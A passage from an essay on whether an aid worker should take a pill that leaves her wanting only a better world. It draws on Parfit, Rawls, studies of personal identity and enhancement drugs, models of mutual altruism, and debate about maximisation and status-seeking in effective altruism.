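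So she has some reason to mind not surviving, but she would lose 40 of the 60 points even if she survived. Parfit thought that connectedness is much of what matters in survival and that it comes in degrees, which allows a middle position. If she felt half connected to the woman who would wake up, she might count half of that woman's comforts, which would put the pill life at 42.5.

She may also have a moral reason to care. If the woman who wakes up is a new person, she never agreed to anything, and the chemist has created her to do a job. An altruist who minds how people are treated might find that troubling even if the new woman doesn't complain.

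### The nobleman's promise

A person can also lose herself by refusing to change. In a story by Parfit, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

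In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought the man's wife might plausibly feel that the older man couldn't release her from her promise, as if she had obligations to two different people. She might feel that doing what her husband now wanted would betray the young man she had married.

The nobleman and the aid worker both fear that comfort will wear away their ideals. The nobleman's document restrains the man he may become, whereas the pill would keep him from becoming that man. The document also controls only one decision. He can grow fond of his estates, resent his wife and quarrel with her every evening, and the peasants will still get the land. If he had taken the pill instead, he would never have asked for the land back and his wife wouldn't have had to refuse him, but he would have cared about her no more than about any of the peasants.

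His standard gives the aid worker an argument for the pill. Suppose she regards her concern for the children as essential to her, and expects twenty years of applause and warm flats to erode it. Then she risks ceasing to exist if she refuses the pill, and would survive if she took it. The argument works only if that concern is the one thing essential to her. If she also regards loving her husband as essential, the pill would certainly end that love in order to protect her from the risk of losing her concern for the children.

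The nobleman's declaration also can't make him literally a different person. A borrower who announced that thrift was essential to him couldn't escape his debts by becoming a spendthrift. Parfit didn't claim that the young and old noblemen were two different people, and his story is more convincing as a description of what the wife might feel.

The argument is less convincing with the characters reversed. Suppose the aid worker, before taking the pill, makes her husband promise never to let her sell their flat. Afterwards she asks him to release her so she can spend the money on nets. He may feel as loyal to the woman he married as the nobleman's wife felt to the young socialist. But some readers who admired the wife's refusal will now want the husband to give way, because this time the later self wants to be generous.

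### Kinder or crueller

Kevin Tobia suspected that judgements about identity often work like this. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) begins with Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod piercing his skull in 1848. Gage reportedly became so much crueller that friends and relatives said he was "no longer Gage", though historians dispute how much he changed. Philosophers have used his case to suggest that a large enough change seems to end a person's identity. Tobia asked what people would have thought if the accident had made Gage kinder.

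He recruited 140 people online and gave each of them one of two stories. In one, a kind man called Phineas becomes cruel after the accident. In the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. The participants then read about two characters, Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person, and Bart, who thinks that Phineas no longer exists and has been replaced by somebody else. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36). Both averages were on Art's side of the midpoint, so even the people who read about Phineas becoming cruel leaned, on average, towards thinking that he was still the same person.

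Tobia then tested the nobleman story on another 140 people. Half read Parfit's original and half read a reversed version, in which a young man wants to keep his land and fears that he will one day want to give it away. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version (*d* = 0.40). The standard deviations, test statistic and significance level he reported are inconsistent with one another, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

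The second experiment is also hard to interpret. Participants read that the wife was free to do what the old man asked if Art was right, but not if Bart was. Siding with Bart gives the peasants the land in the original story, while siding with Art does so in the reversed one. A participant who just wanted the peasants to have the land would produce Tobia's result without having any view about identity.

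Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie, a mentally disabled man, highly intelligent, but he later loses his new abilities. Readers tend to think that Charlie survives the improvement, and one critic describes the decline as a moment of death, yet Charlie ends up much as he began. Suppose the aid worker takes the pill and then an antidote that restores all her old desires. An observer who thinks the pill improves her may say that she survives the pill but not the antidote, although she finishes exactly as she started. Numerical identity can't depend in this way on whether a change is an improvement. If people's judgements about identity do, they probably express approval or disappointment, much as people do when they say "I'm not myself today".

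Whether the pill makes the aid worker better depends on who is judging. A colleague who wants more nets delivered may feel that she has finally become herself, while her husband may feel, as Gage's friends did about him, that she is no longer the same person.

Tobia's participants read about changes that nobody had chosen. In the *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might be more willing to call Gage the same man if he consciously embraced the changes in his character. The aid worker does embrace hers, so if Rowe is right, people should be more inclined to think she is still the same person.

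### Losing a conscience and losing a taste in music

A second line of research compares the parts of the mind. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans one of five stories about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In the control version his mind doesn't change. In the others he loses the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree):

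| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Losing his desires and losing his memories each raised the average by roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation over the control version, judging by the published test statistics. But only losing his conscience took the average past the neutral midpoint.

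The version without desires is the closest to the aid worker's case, since she loses most of hers. But Jim also loses the desire to help anyone, which she keeps. She also keeps her memories, which seem to matter somewhat to whether she survives. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes earlier experiments in which people tended to judge that a man was still himself after a brain transplant if he kept his memories, though it also warns of problems with the method.

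In their next study, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits and left everything else alone. Participants rated how much a person would change, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). The average rating was 61 per cent for moral traits, 52 for personality, 40 for non-moral desires and preferences, 39 for memories and 38 for perception. The gap between moral traits and desires was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

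These pills are the closest in this research to the aid worker's, but each changes only one trait, so we can't add up the percentages to find out what happens when hundreds of desires vanish together. The researchers also sorted desires into moral and non-moral ones, and it is hard to know where her love for her husband belongs. Losing a liking for jazz is a change of taste, but if she stopped loving her husband, many people would say that she had become colder or less loyal, which is a change in moral character. Removing empathy for the suffering of others scored 64 per cent. The aid worker's pill leaves her wish to end suffering, but she would no longer feel for her husband in particular.

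The main finding held up in the one replication listed in FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The entry says that this 2025 study, by Feldman and Wong, also compared morality with ideology and religion. That comparison is relevant because the pill leaves someone with a single cause, and onlookers might see her devotion to it as virtue or as fanaticism.

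### Drugs that change people

In *Addiction, identity, morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2018) asked the same question about drug addiction instead of injury by an iron rod, in six studies with a total of 3,620 American participants. In the first, 235 people read that a man named Jim had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction, and rated how much he had changed as a person, from 0 to 100. The averages were 74 for becoming addicted and 65 for recovering (*d* = 0.45). But the same two stories produced almost identical averages in the second study, and an exact repeat with 329 people found a much smaller difference (*d* = 0.19) that could easily have been chance.

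The pattern became clearer when the researchers specified how the drug changed Jim's character. In a study of 579 people, either a recreational drug or a medicine made him more responsible, committed to his goals and reliable as a friend, or made him less so. Participants thought he had changed more when he got worse than when he improved, whether he got worse by starting the recreational drug (*d* = 0.44) or by stopping the medicine (*d* = 0.32). A preregistered study of 1,178 people, which added four characters, found the same thing.

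In that larger study, the characters who improved by starting a medicine still scored 64 out of 100 for change. Participants also rated how far each character had moved from their "true self". Those who improved by taking a medicine scored 38, and those who improved by giving up a recreational drug scored 27. Both groups seemed fairly close to their true selves, but quitting a drug seemed slightly more like a return to the true self than starting a medicine did.

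By the standards of Earp and colleagues' stories, the aid worker would become both better and worse when she started taking the pill, because she would be more committed to her goal but less reliable as a friend. None of the stories has those traits changing in opposite directions, so the results don't show which would count for more.

The scores may also not show whether participants think the original person survives. Someone can change by 64 out of 100 and still be the same individual, with the same debts. A participant who says that Jim is "not really the same person anymore" may mean only that he is very different. *One—But Not the Same* examines what people mean by "same person". Tobia's Art and Bart case comes closer to testing judgments about numerical identity, because Bart says outright that the original man no longer exists. It may be significant that most of Tobia's participants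 leaned towards Art.

### What people say they would take

None of these people had to decide whether to take a pill. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) came closer to that decision in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, which reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. According to Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008), their most common reason for refusing was that the pill would "fundamentally change who I am". Strohminger and Nichols note that people were most reluctant to enhance empathy and kindness.

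The reluctance depended on how the drug was described, so it may not mean that hardly anyone would take the aid worker's pill. When an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred the drugs for less fundamental ones. The LessWrong commenter who wanted the pill spoke of removing counterproductive motives that evolution had put there, which is close to the enabling slogan. Someone who heard that the same pill would make her stop loving her husband might answer differently.

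Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral views about an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. So a person could morally approve of the aid worker's pill and think it should be legal without wanting to take it.

As Gizmodo's *If You Could Take a Pill to Improve Your Creativity, Would You?* reports, Laura Cabrera and colleagues had 1,408 people in Canada and the United States each read about somebody using a pill to enhance one of twelve abilities or traits, such as attention, mood or creativity. Participants then said how comfortable they were with it. They were more comfortable with enhancing creativity, for example, than mood. They also tended to be less comfortable the more they thought the pill changed a person's core features, and more comfortable the more they thought it would help the person succeed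 in life, but both correlations were modest.

The people who felt uncomfortable mostly said that the enhancement wasn't needed. That objection would be strange for the aid worker's pill, since the children need the nets whether or not she needs to change. In the survey, the person who took the pill would also benefit from it. The aid worker would make the sacrifice and strangers would benefit, so people might find it easier to admire her for taking the pill than to take it themselves.

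All these drugs improve or remove something and leave the rest of a person's wants in place. To test the aid worker's pill, researchers would have to describe one that removed every final goal except improving the world, and say roughly how many more children it would save. They could ask some participants to imagine taking it and others to imagine that their spouse had taken it. They would also need to ask separately whether the person had survived and whether she was still like herself, because a participant might well say that his wife would still be liable for her old fines and also that he would miss her.

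## Whether someone who wanted only a better world would make one

To run that survey, researchers would have to decide how many more children to say the pill would save. The earlier examples assumed that the aid worker would do much more for the world after taking it. Whether she would depends on what she counts as a better world, and on whether people with one aim get more done than people with several.

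### What the others are here for

The old joke from the LessWrong thread goes: if we are here to make others happy, what are the others here for? It makes fun of a goal that consists entirely of other people's goals. If the aid worker wants only what her husband wants, and he wants only what she wants, they will have trouble choosing a restaurant because neither has a preference for the other to satisfy.

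Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, made the same point about perfect altruists. A perfect altruist wants whatever would be approved by an impartial spectator who sympathises equally with everybody. Rawls imagined a group in which each person votes to do what everyone else wants to do. The group settles nothing because it has nothing to decide. A perfect altruist can get what he wants only if somebody else has "independent, or first-order, desires", meaning desires that aren't about satisfying other people's. Rawls thought a question of justice can arise only if at least two people have such desires.

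Since the chemist offers the pill only to the aid worker, she will still have people to help who haven't taken it. Even if half the district took the pill, they could still look after the other half. The joke becomes a real objection only when nearly everyone has taken the pill, and even then its force depends on what "better" means.

### Two people who share each other's satisfaction

Economists have studied what happens when people's satisfactions depend on one another. Suppose that each spouse's satisfaction is their own enjoyment plus a fraction *a* of the other's satisfaction. With *e* for enjoyment and *s* for satisfaction,

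s₁ = e₁ + a·s₂ and s₂ = e₂ + a·s₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s₁ = (e₁ + a·e₂) / (1 − a²), and s₂ has the same formula with the two enjoyments swapped. If the aid worker's enjoyment is 10, her husband's is 4 and *a* is 0.5, her satisfaction is 12/0.75, or 16, and his is 9/0.75, or 12. Her 10 gives him 5, which gives her another 2.5, which gives him another 1.25. Each addition is half the previous one, so the total approaches a limit.

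If *a* rises to 0.9, their satisfactions are about 72 and 68, although neither is enjoying anything more than before. If *a* is 1, there is no solution, because her satisfaction would have to be 10 more than his and his 4 more than hers.

In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) discuss several ways such systems go wrong. In one case, from an earlier paper by David Pearce, each person counts the other's satisfaction double. The equations then give −6 for the aid worker and −8 for her husband, and both numbers would fall if she enjoyed her dinner more. Ray and Vohra call this kind of solution absurd. If she lost one unit of enjoyment, he would actually lose two, she would then lose four more, and the losses would grow without end. In another case, each person's satisfaction is the square root of the other's, so both could be at 0 or both at 1, like a couple who might be happy together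 or miserable together.

Suppose both spouses take the pill, and for each of them a better world means that the other is satisfied. Their own enjoyments no longer count, so the equations for their satisfaction become s₁ = s₂ and s₂ = s₁. Any equal pair of numbers solves these equations, including zero and zero or a million and a million, and nothing about the dinner, the flat or the weather determines which pair is correct.

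Even a very small amount of self-concern fixes this. Suppose each spouse's satisfaction is a weighted average, with 1 per cent of the weight on their own enjoyment and 99 per cent on the other's satisfaction. With enjoyments of 10 and 4, their satisfactions are about 7.02 and 6.98. Two very unselfish spouses could therefore still decide what to order, and the difficulty affects only people who want nothing at all for themselves.

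Larger groups are harder to handle. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to work out when people who care about each other's satisfaction still each have a single definite way of valuing how goods are shared out. In simple cases like these, the requirement is roughly that the weights a person gives to other people's satisfaction add up to less than one, the weight they give their own enjoyment. Two people who each give the other a weight of one half meet this requirement, but three people who each give both of the others one half do not. If each of the three has an enjoyment of 10, each one's satisfaction would have to be 10 greater than itself, which is impossible. If eight billion people all counted one another equally, each could give each other person a weight of less than one eight-billionth.

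People can avoid the problem by caring about each other's enjoyment rather than satisfaction. The couple then score 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 and 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and neither score feeds back into the other. A goal that concerns what people experience also avoids the problem. Even if everyone took the pill, fever would still feel dreadful and music would still sound good, so people could improve the world by delivering nets to one another. However, some philosophers think that pain is bad only because the person who feels it wants it to stop. Someone who took the pill would want her own pain to stop only because it makes the world worse, so on that view the circularity returns.

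Ray and Vohra also proved a result about people who affect one another only through their satisfactions, in systems that have none of the faults above. Any outcome in which nobody could gain by changing their own behaviour alone is then *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The result holds equally well for people who hate each other, so it isn't a reason to prefer a world of altruists. It also doesn't cover direct effects, such as the protection a mosquito net gives a child however satisfied or dissatisfied the aid worker is.

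### Which better world

The pill doesn't change the aid worker's beliefs, so afterwards she will want the better world she already has in mind. But that could mean wanting whatever would really make the world better, or wanting the particular things she now thinks would do so, such as fewer deaths from malaria. In the second case, if she learned in ten years that clean water would save more lives, she would agree but still want to deliver nets. That would be worse for the children, so anyone who endorses the pill presumably means the first kind of wanting.

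Even then, she will have to decide between people whose interests conflict. Suppose a lorry-load of bed nets would save ten children in a town by the main road, or seven in remote villages where families are much poorer. Either choice would improve the world. Rawls wrote that benevolence is "at sea" when the people it embraces have opposing claims, since wanting the good of each person provides no principle for choosing between them.

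One possible principle is to add up everyone's pleasures and subtract their pains. Rawls's impartial spectator does this by imagining himself in each person's place in turn, as if he were going to live all their lives one after another. He would send the nets to the town. Rawls contrasted this with an idea he found in Thomas Nagel. Suppose a benevolent person knew she would split into all the members of a society, each with only their own life and memories. The one who became a villager without a net would not also live the life of the child in town who received one.

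Rawls thought this person would be more likely to choose his two principles of justice than the greatest total happiness. His principles secure equal basic liberties for everybody and, roughly, allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He admitted that the thought experiment doesn't clearly settle what she would choose, and the pill doesn't settle it either. A taker who wanted the greatest total happiness would drive to the town, and one who agreed with Rawls might drive to the villages, each undistracted by other concerns.

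This single-mindedness is dangerous if the view is wrong. Suppose the aid worker has always measured success by the number of children saved from malaria. For a new campaign, she hires the best nurses from the district hospital at double their pay. The campaign saves 200 children. Meanwhile, 250 more patients than usual die at the hospital, and nobody at the charity counts them.

Before taking the pill, she might have found out what was wrong. An old friend who works at the hospital has stopped returning her calls, and the head nurse was rude to her at a party. Wanting to keep a friend and disliking being snubbed are odd reasons to review a health programme, but they would have made her ask why. After the pill, her friend's anger would matter to her only as information or as a harm to someone, and she might dismiss it as an attempt to protect the hospital's budget.

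Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay for effective altruists, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, that a person who tries to get as much as possible of one thing will sacrifice everything else for it. He called this a terrible idea unless she is very sure she has picked the right thing, and he thought effective altruists were confused and divided about what they were trying to maximise. He thought most of them avoided the worst dangers because they were moderate people with a mixture of values, who didn't follow the principle to its conclusion. Someone who took the pill would lose most of that mixture.

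A defender of the pill can reply that the aid worker may have read Karnofsky too. If she knows that zealots do harm, she will still know it afterwards, and she will have a purely altruistic reason to be careful. She could make it a rule never to lie to villagers and never to hire nurses without consulting the hospital. This is a good reply, but rules that she follows only for their results have a weakness. She will be most tempted to make an exception when she feels sure that the exception would do more good, which is how she will feel when she is confidently mistaken. A woman who finds lying shameful may refuse to lie even when she can't see what is wrong with the argument for it. (Shame can also stop her doing useful things, like asking rich strangers for money.)

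It would be safer to give a colleague with ordinary motives the power to stop the pill taker's projects, provided she couldn't take that power back during an argument. She could accept this without resentment, since she would have no pride to hurt. But she would have to see the need for it, and people who are wrong about what would improve the world can also misjudge how likely they are to be wrong.

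### Low taxes and Napoleon

The argument that she would achieve more, if she has the right idea of a better world, rests on Sotala's claim that the wish for prestige diverts effort from the cause. *The curse of identity* describes a time when this nearly happened to him. In 2010 he was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the future of artificial intelligence, and helped Yudkowsky with a book. Mostly he surfed the internet or played a computer game while sitting next to Yudkowsky to make sure he kept writing. Sotala was unhappy because he felt that anyone could do the job. Then a colleague, Anna Salamon, suggested that he might be unusually well suited to it, since so many people would feel the same way and prefer to do something else.

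Someone who had taken the pill would have needed no such talk. She would have asked whether the book mattered and whether she was the best person to sit there. She also wouldn't feel, as Sotala says people often do after a good deed, that she had earned the right to be a little selfish.

One commenter had planned to go to medical school and join Doctors Without Borders, although he was much better at mathematics than at biology. Biology frustrated him, and he ended up as a graduate student in philosophy. He later thought he would have done more good by studying computer science or engineering and donating part of a high salary. People who wanted to do good never liked his advice to become lawyers and donate their earnings.

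Others in the thread thought it better to make use of the wish for status. One of them, borrowing a comparison from Michael Vassar, said that a 10 per cent tax in a capitalist economy raises more revenue in the long run than a nominal 100 per cent tax in a communist one, because people produce more when they get something out of it. Similarly, a person who seeks status and expects real recognition will work hard, keep promises and acquire skills, and can use some of that ability to save the world.

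The comparison is convincing for a person who tries to force herself to be selfless. Another commenter had tried this after deciding when young that seeking status was evil. He second-guessed everything he did, gave up whatever looked like showing off, and became "terribly passive and self-effacing". He later decided he should shape his wish for status instead of suppressing it.

But it is less convincing about the pill. High taxes reduce output because workers want to use their money for something else. After the pill, the aid worker would want only to improve the world. Suppose she now puts in 60 hours of real effort in an average week and spends 24 of them improving the world. If all her effort went to the world after the pill, she would do less for it only if her total fell below 24 hours. Illness or depression could cause that, but feeling overtaxed wouldn't.

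Another comment used supply and demand to argue for mixed motives. Someone who wants to save the world and to conserve her energy will do a certain amount of good. If she also wants her peers to respect her, each hour of good work brings a further reward, so she will probably do more. This is a plausible objection to a pill that removed only the desire for respect, because the aid worker might then stay at home. It doesn't apply to the replacing pill, which would also remove her desire to conserve energy.

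The pill may still do her harm that an account of rewards would miss. Under the offer, her abilities stay unchanged, but some abilities seem to depend on wanting things. She may be a good speaker partly because a full hall excites her. After the pill she would know the same facts and jokes, but might deliver them flatly. If the donors noticed and gave less, there would be fewer nets to send out.

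Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether the wish for status makes a good ally. One said that Napoleon would be a better ally than a drug addict who thinks ten minutes ahead, so people should help their status-seeking parts become more like Napoleon, with strategy, long-term plans and an understanding that excuses don't change anything. Another replied, in mock-biblical language, that this was a deal with the devil. This commenter said that a person's wish for justice is as weak beside her selfish motives as a human would be beside a far more intelligent machine, and that a teaspoon of sewage is enough to spoil a barrel of wine.

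The sewage comparison seems wrong, since people with mixed motives have delivered a great many nets. The worry about power is more serious. Napoleon was a useful ally to people who shared his goals, and an aid worker with a shrewd, patient wish for status will do excellent work as long as her reputation depends on results. But a funder might ask her whether another team would make better use of her grant, when the true answer is yes. If she had taken the pill, she would hand over the money. Without the pill, an addict's craving would lead her to say something obviously selfish, while her wish for status would lead her to write a thoughtful memo on why the other team isn't ready, and she might believe it.

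Sotala took a position between the two. He didn't expect to ignore status, and said he only wanted to keep it from misleading him into thinking that the most prestigious path was also the most useful. He might then give up a path that offered nothing except prestige for one somewhat less prestigious and much more useful. When another commenter claimed to do something similar by channelling the drive for status, somebody warned that the subconscious would find loopholes.

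### Burnout and mixed motives

All these stories are anecdotes, and one of them suggests the pill could backfire. Sotala's other failure began in 2006, when he started university convinced that he was working on the most important problem in the world. He taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed, and took twice the recommended number of courses. After a year or two he burned out, and he still hadn't fully recovered when he wrote the essay in 2011. His bachelor's degree took five years, the official target for a bachelor's and a master's together.

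He blamed prestige, because spending every waking hour at work had looked like devotion. But someone with no interest in prestige could make the same mistake by misjudging how much rest she needed. An ordinary exhausted student wants to lie down, see her friends and watch something silly, and these wishes sometimes make her stop before she decides she should. The aid worker would still feel tired after taking the pill, but she would rest only if she judged that resting would help. People who believe their work is urgent tend to judge they can manage another week.

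Research on people at work partly supports both sides. In *Does Intrinsic Motivation Fuel the Prosocial Fire?* (2008), the psychologist Adam Grant studied 58 firefighters and 140 fundraising callers. The wish to help others was more strongly linked to longer overtime among the firefighters, and to better performance among the callers, when people also enjoyed the work itself. This suggests that the aid worker might do less good after the pill, because she would no longer want to do her job for its own sake.

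On the other hand, Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues found in 2014 that extra motives can be a hindrance. They followed more than 10,000 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Cadets with strong motives internal to military service were more likely to become officers and stay in the army, but less so if they also had strong instrumental motives, such as wanting a good job later. The aid worker's wish for applause may be more like wanting a good job than like enjoying the work. If so, the aid worker would do better without it.

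Both studies looked at existing differences between people, so they don't show what would happen if somebody's motives changed. None of the firefighters or cadets had only one motive, either. At most, the studies suggest that it matters which other motives a person has, and the replacing pill removes the helpful ones along with the rest.

### A world of pure do-gooders

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked what would happen if everyone were a *pure do-gooder*, someone who always tries to do whatever would make things go best. He argued that this might well be worse than if people had some other motives. Much of people's happiness comes from having strong desires and acting on them, including their love for particular people and their wish to do their work well. Pure do-gooders would have to act against most of these desires or suppress them, so the loss of happiness could be enormous even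 if each person always chose the best action open to them.

Parfit compared such a world with one in which people had the best motives they could have. He didn't claim that it would be worse than the actual world, where people do a lot of harm out of greed and indifference. In one of his examples, Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She benefits her child because she loves him. If the only aim is for things to go best, she acts wrongly. But it would be worse if she lost the love that led her to do this, and Parfit thought that this could make her wrongdoing blameless.

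His argument doesn't refute the aim of making things go best, since that aim can itself be a reason to want people to love their children. It is a strong argument against putting the replacing pill in the water supply, but a weaker one against giving a single dose to the aid worker. Her husband would lose her love and their friends would lose some good company, but if she saved dozens more children, the gain would be much larger. The balance would shift as more people took the pill. The first takers would find urgent work that nobody else was doing, but the ten-millionth might give up a marriage and do very little good because others had already hung the nets.

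Even if only one person took the pill, its effects on other people could matter. Friends who see how she has changed may conclude that caring about malaria harms a person's marriage and home life, and give their money to the opera instead. Or they may feel ashamed of how little they do and give more. She would have to include these reactions in her estimate, and they are hard to predict.

### Growing attachments back

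In the paper about John and Anne, Railton used the term *sophisticated consequentialist* for a man who loves his wife directly but would still change his way of life for better results. He introduced the idea through the familiar problem that people who aim only at their own happiness often get less of it than people who become absorbed in friends or a hobby. A clever hedonist would therefore let himself care about other things. In the same way, someone who wants a better world may do more for it if she usually acts from love, curiosity or loyalty.

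Railton gave the example of Juan, who sees his wife Linda only every other week because they work in different places. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good even counting her unhappiness and his guilt if he stayed away. So the trip may be wrong by consequentialist standards. But the best character for Juan may still be one that leads him to take it, because he might do less good over his life if he were the kind of man who always sent the money.

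A woman who had taken the pill could read this and decide that she ought to be more like Juan. If love would keep her healthy, help her notice when she was going wrong and make her better with people, her one remaining goal would give her a reason to want to love her husband again. Whether she could depends on how the pill works. Its effect is permanent, which might mean only that the old goals never return by themselves, or that no new final goal can ever form.

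If new goals can form, she could try to grow some. People who take up running for their health sometimes come to love running. She could eat with her husband every evening, ask about his day and take him to the coast, hoping that habit would turn into affection. He might feel that she was doing it out of duty. She could foresee that, if it worked, she would again have a goal that competed with the nets. So she would want to love him enough to get the benefits, but not so much that she put his birthday ahead of an epidemic. Probably nobody can control love so precisely, and he would probably do her less good if she kept checking how much she loved him.

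If she cannot form new final goals, she can only imitate caring about people for their own sake. She might do this well, since she would remember how she used to behave and have an excellent reason to make the effort. But she would miss the benefits that come from actually being a loving wife, and she would still see her friend at the hospital only as a source of information.

Someone who foresaw all this would have a reason to refuse the pill even if she judged it by the altruistic goal alone. In the earlier example, A, which measures how well her life serves that goal, was 40 without the pill and 75 with it. Suppose she now thinks the pill may work as promised, but that otherwise she will burn out or pursue a mistaken idea of a better world, with an A of 30. The pill then gives a higher A on average than her present life if its chance of success is above 10 in 45, or about 22 per cent.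 But the arrangement that suited both sides of her, in which a colleague chooses her assignments whenever nets are at risk, gave an A of 55. The pill does better than that on average only if its chance of success is above 25 in 45, or about 56 per cent. If she puts the chance at a half, even the friend who speaks only for the children should advise her to refuse the pill and make the arrangement with her colleague instead.
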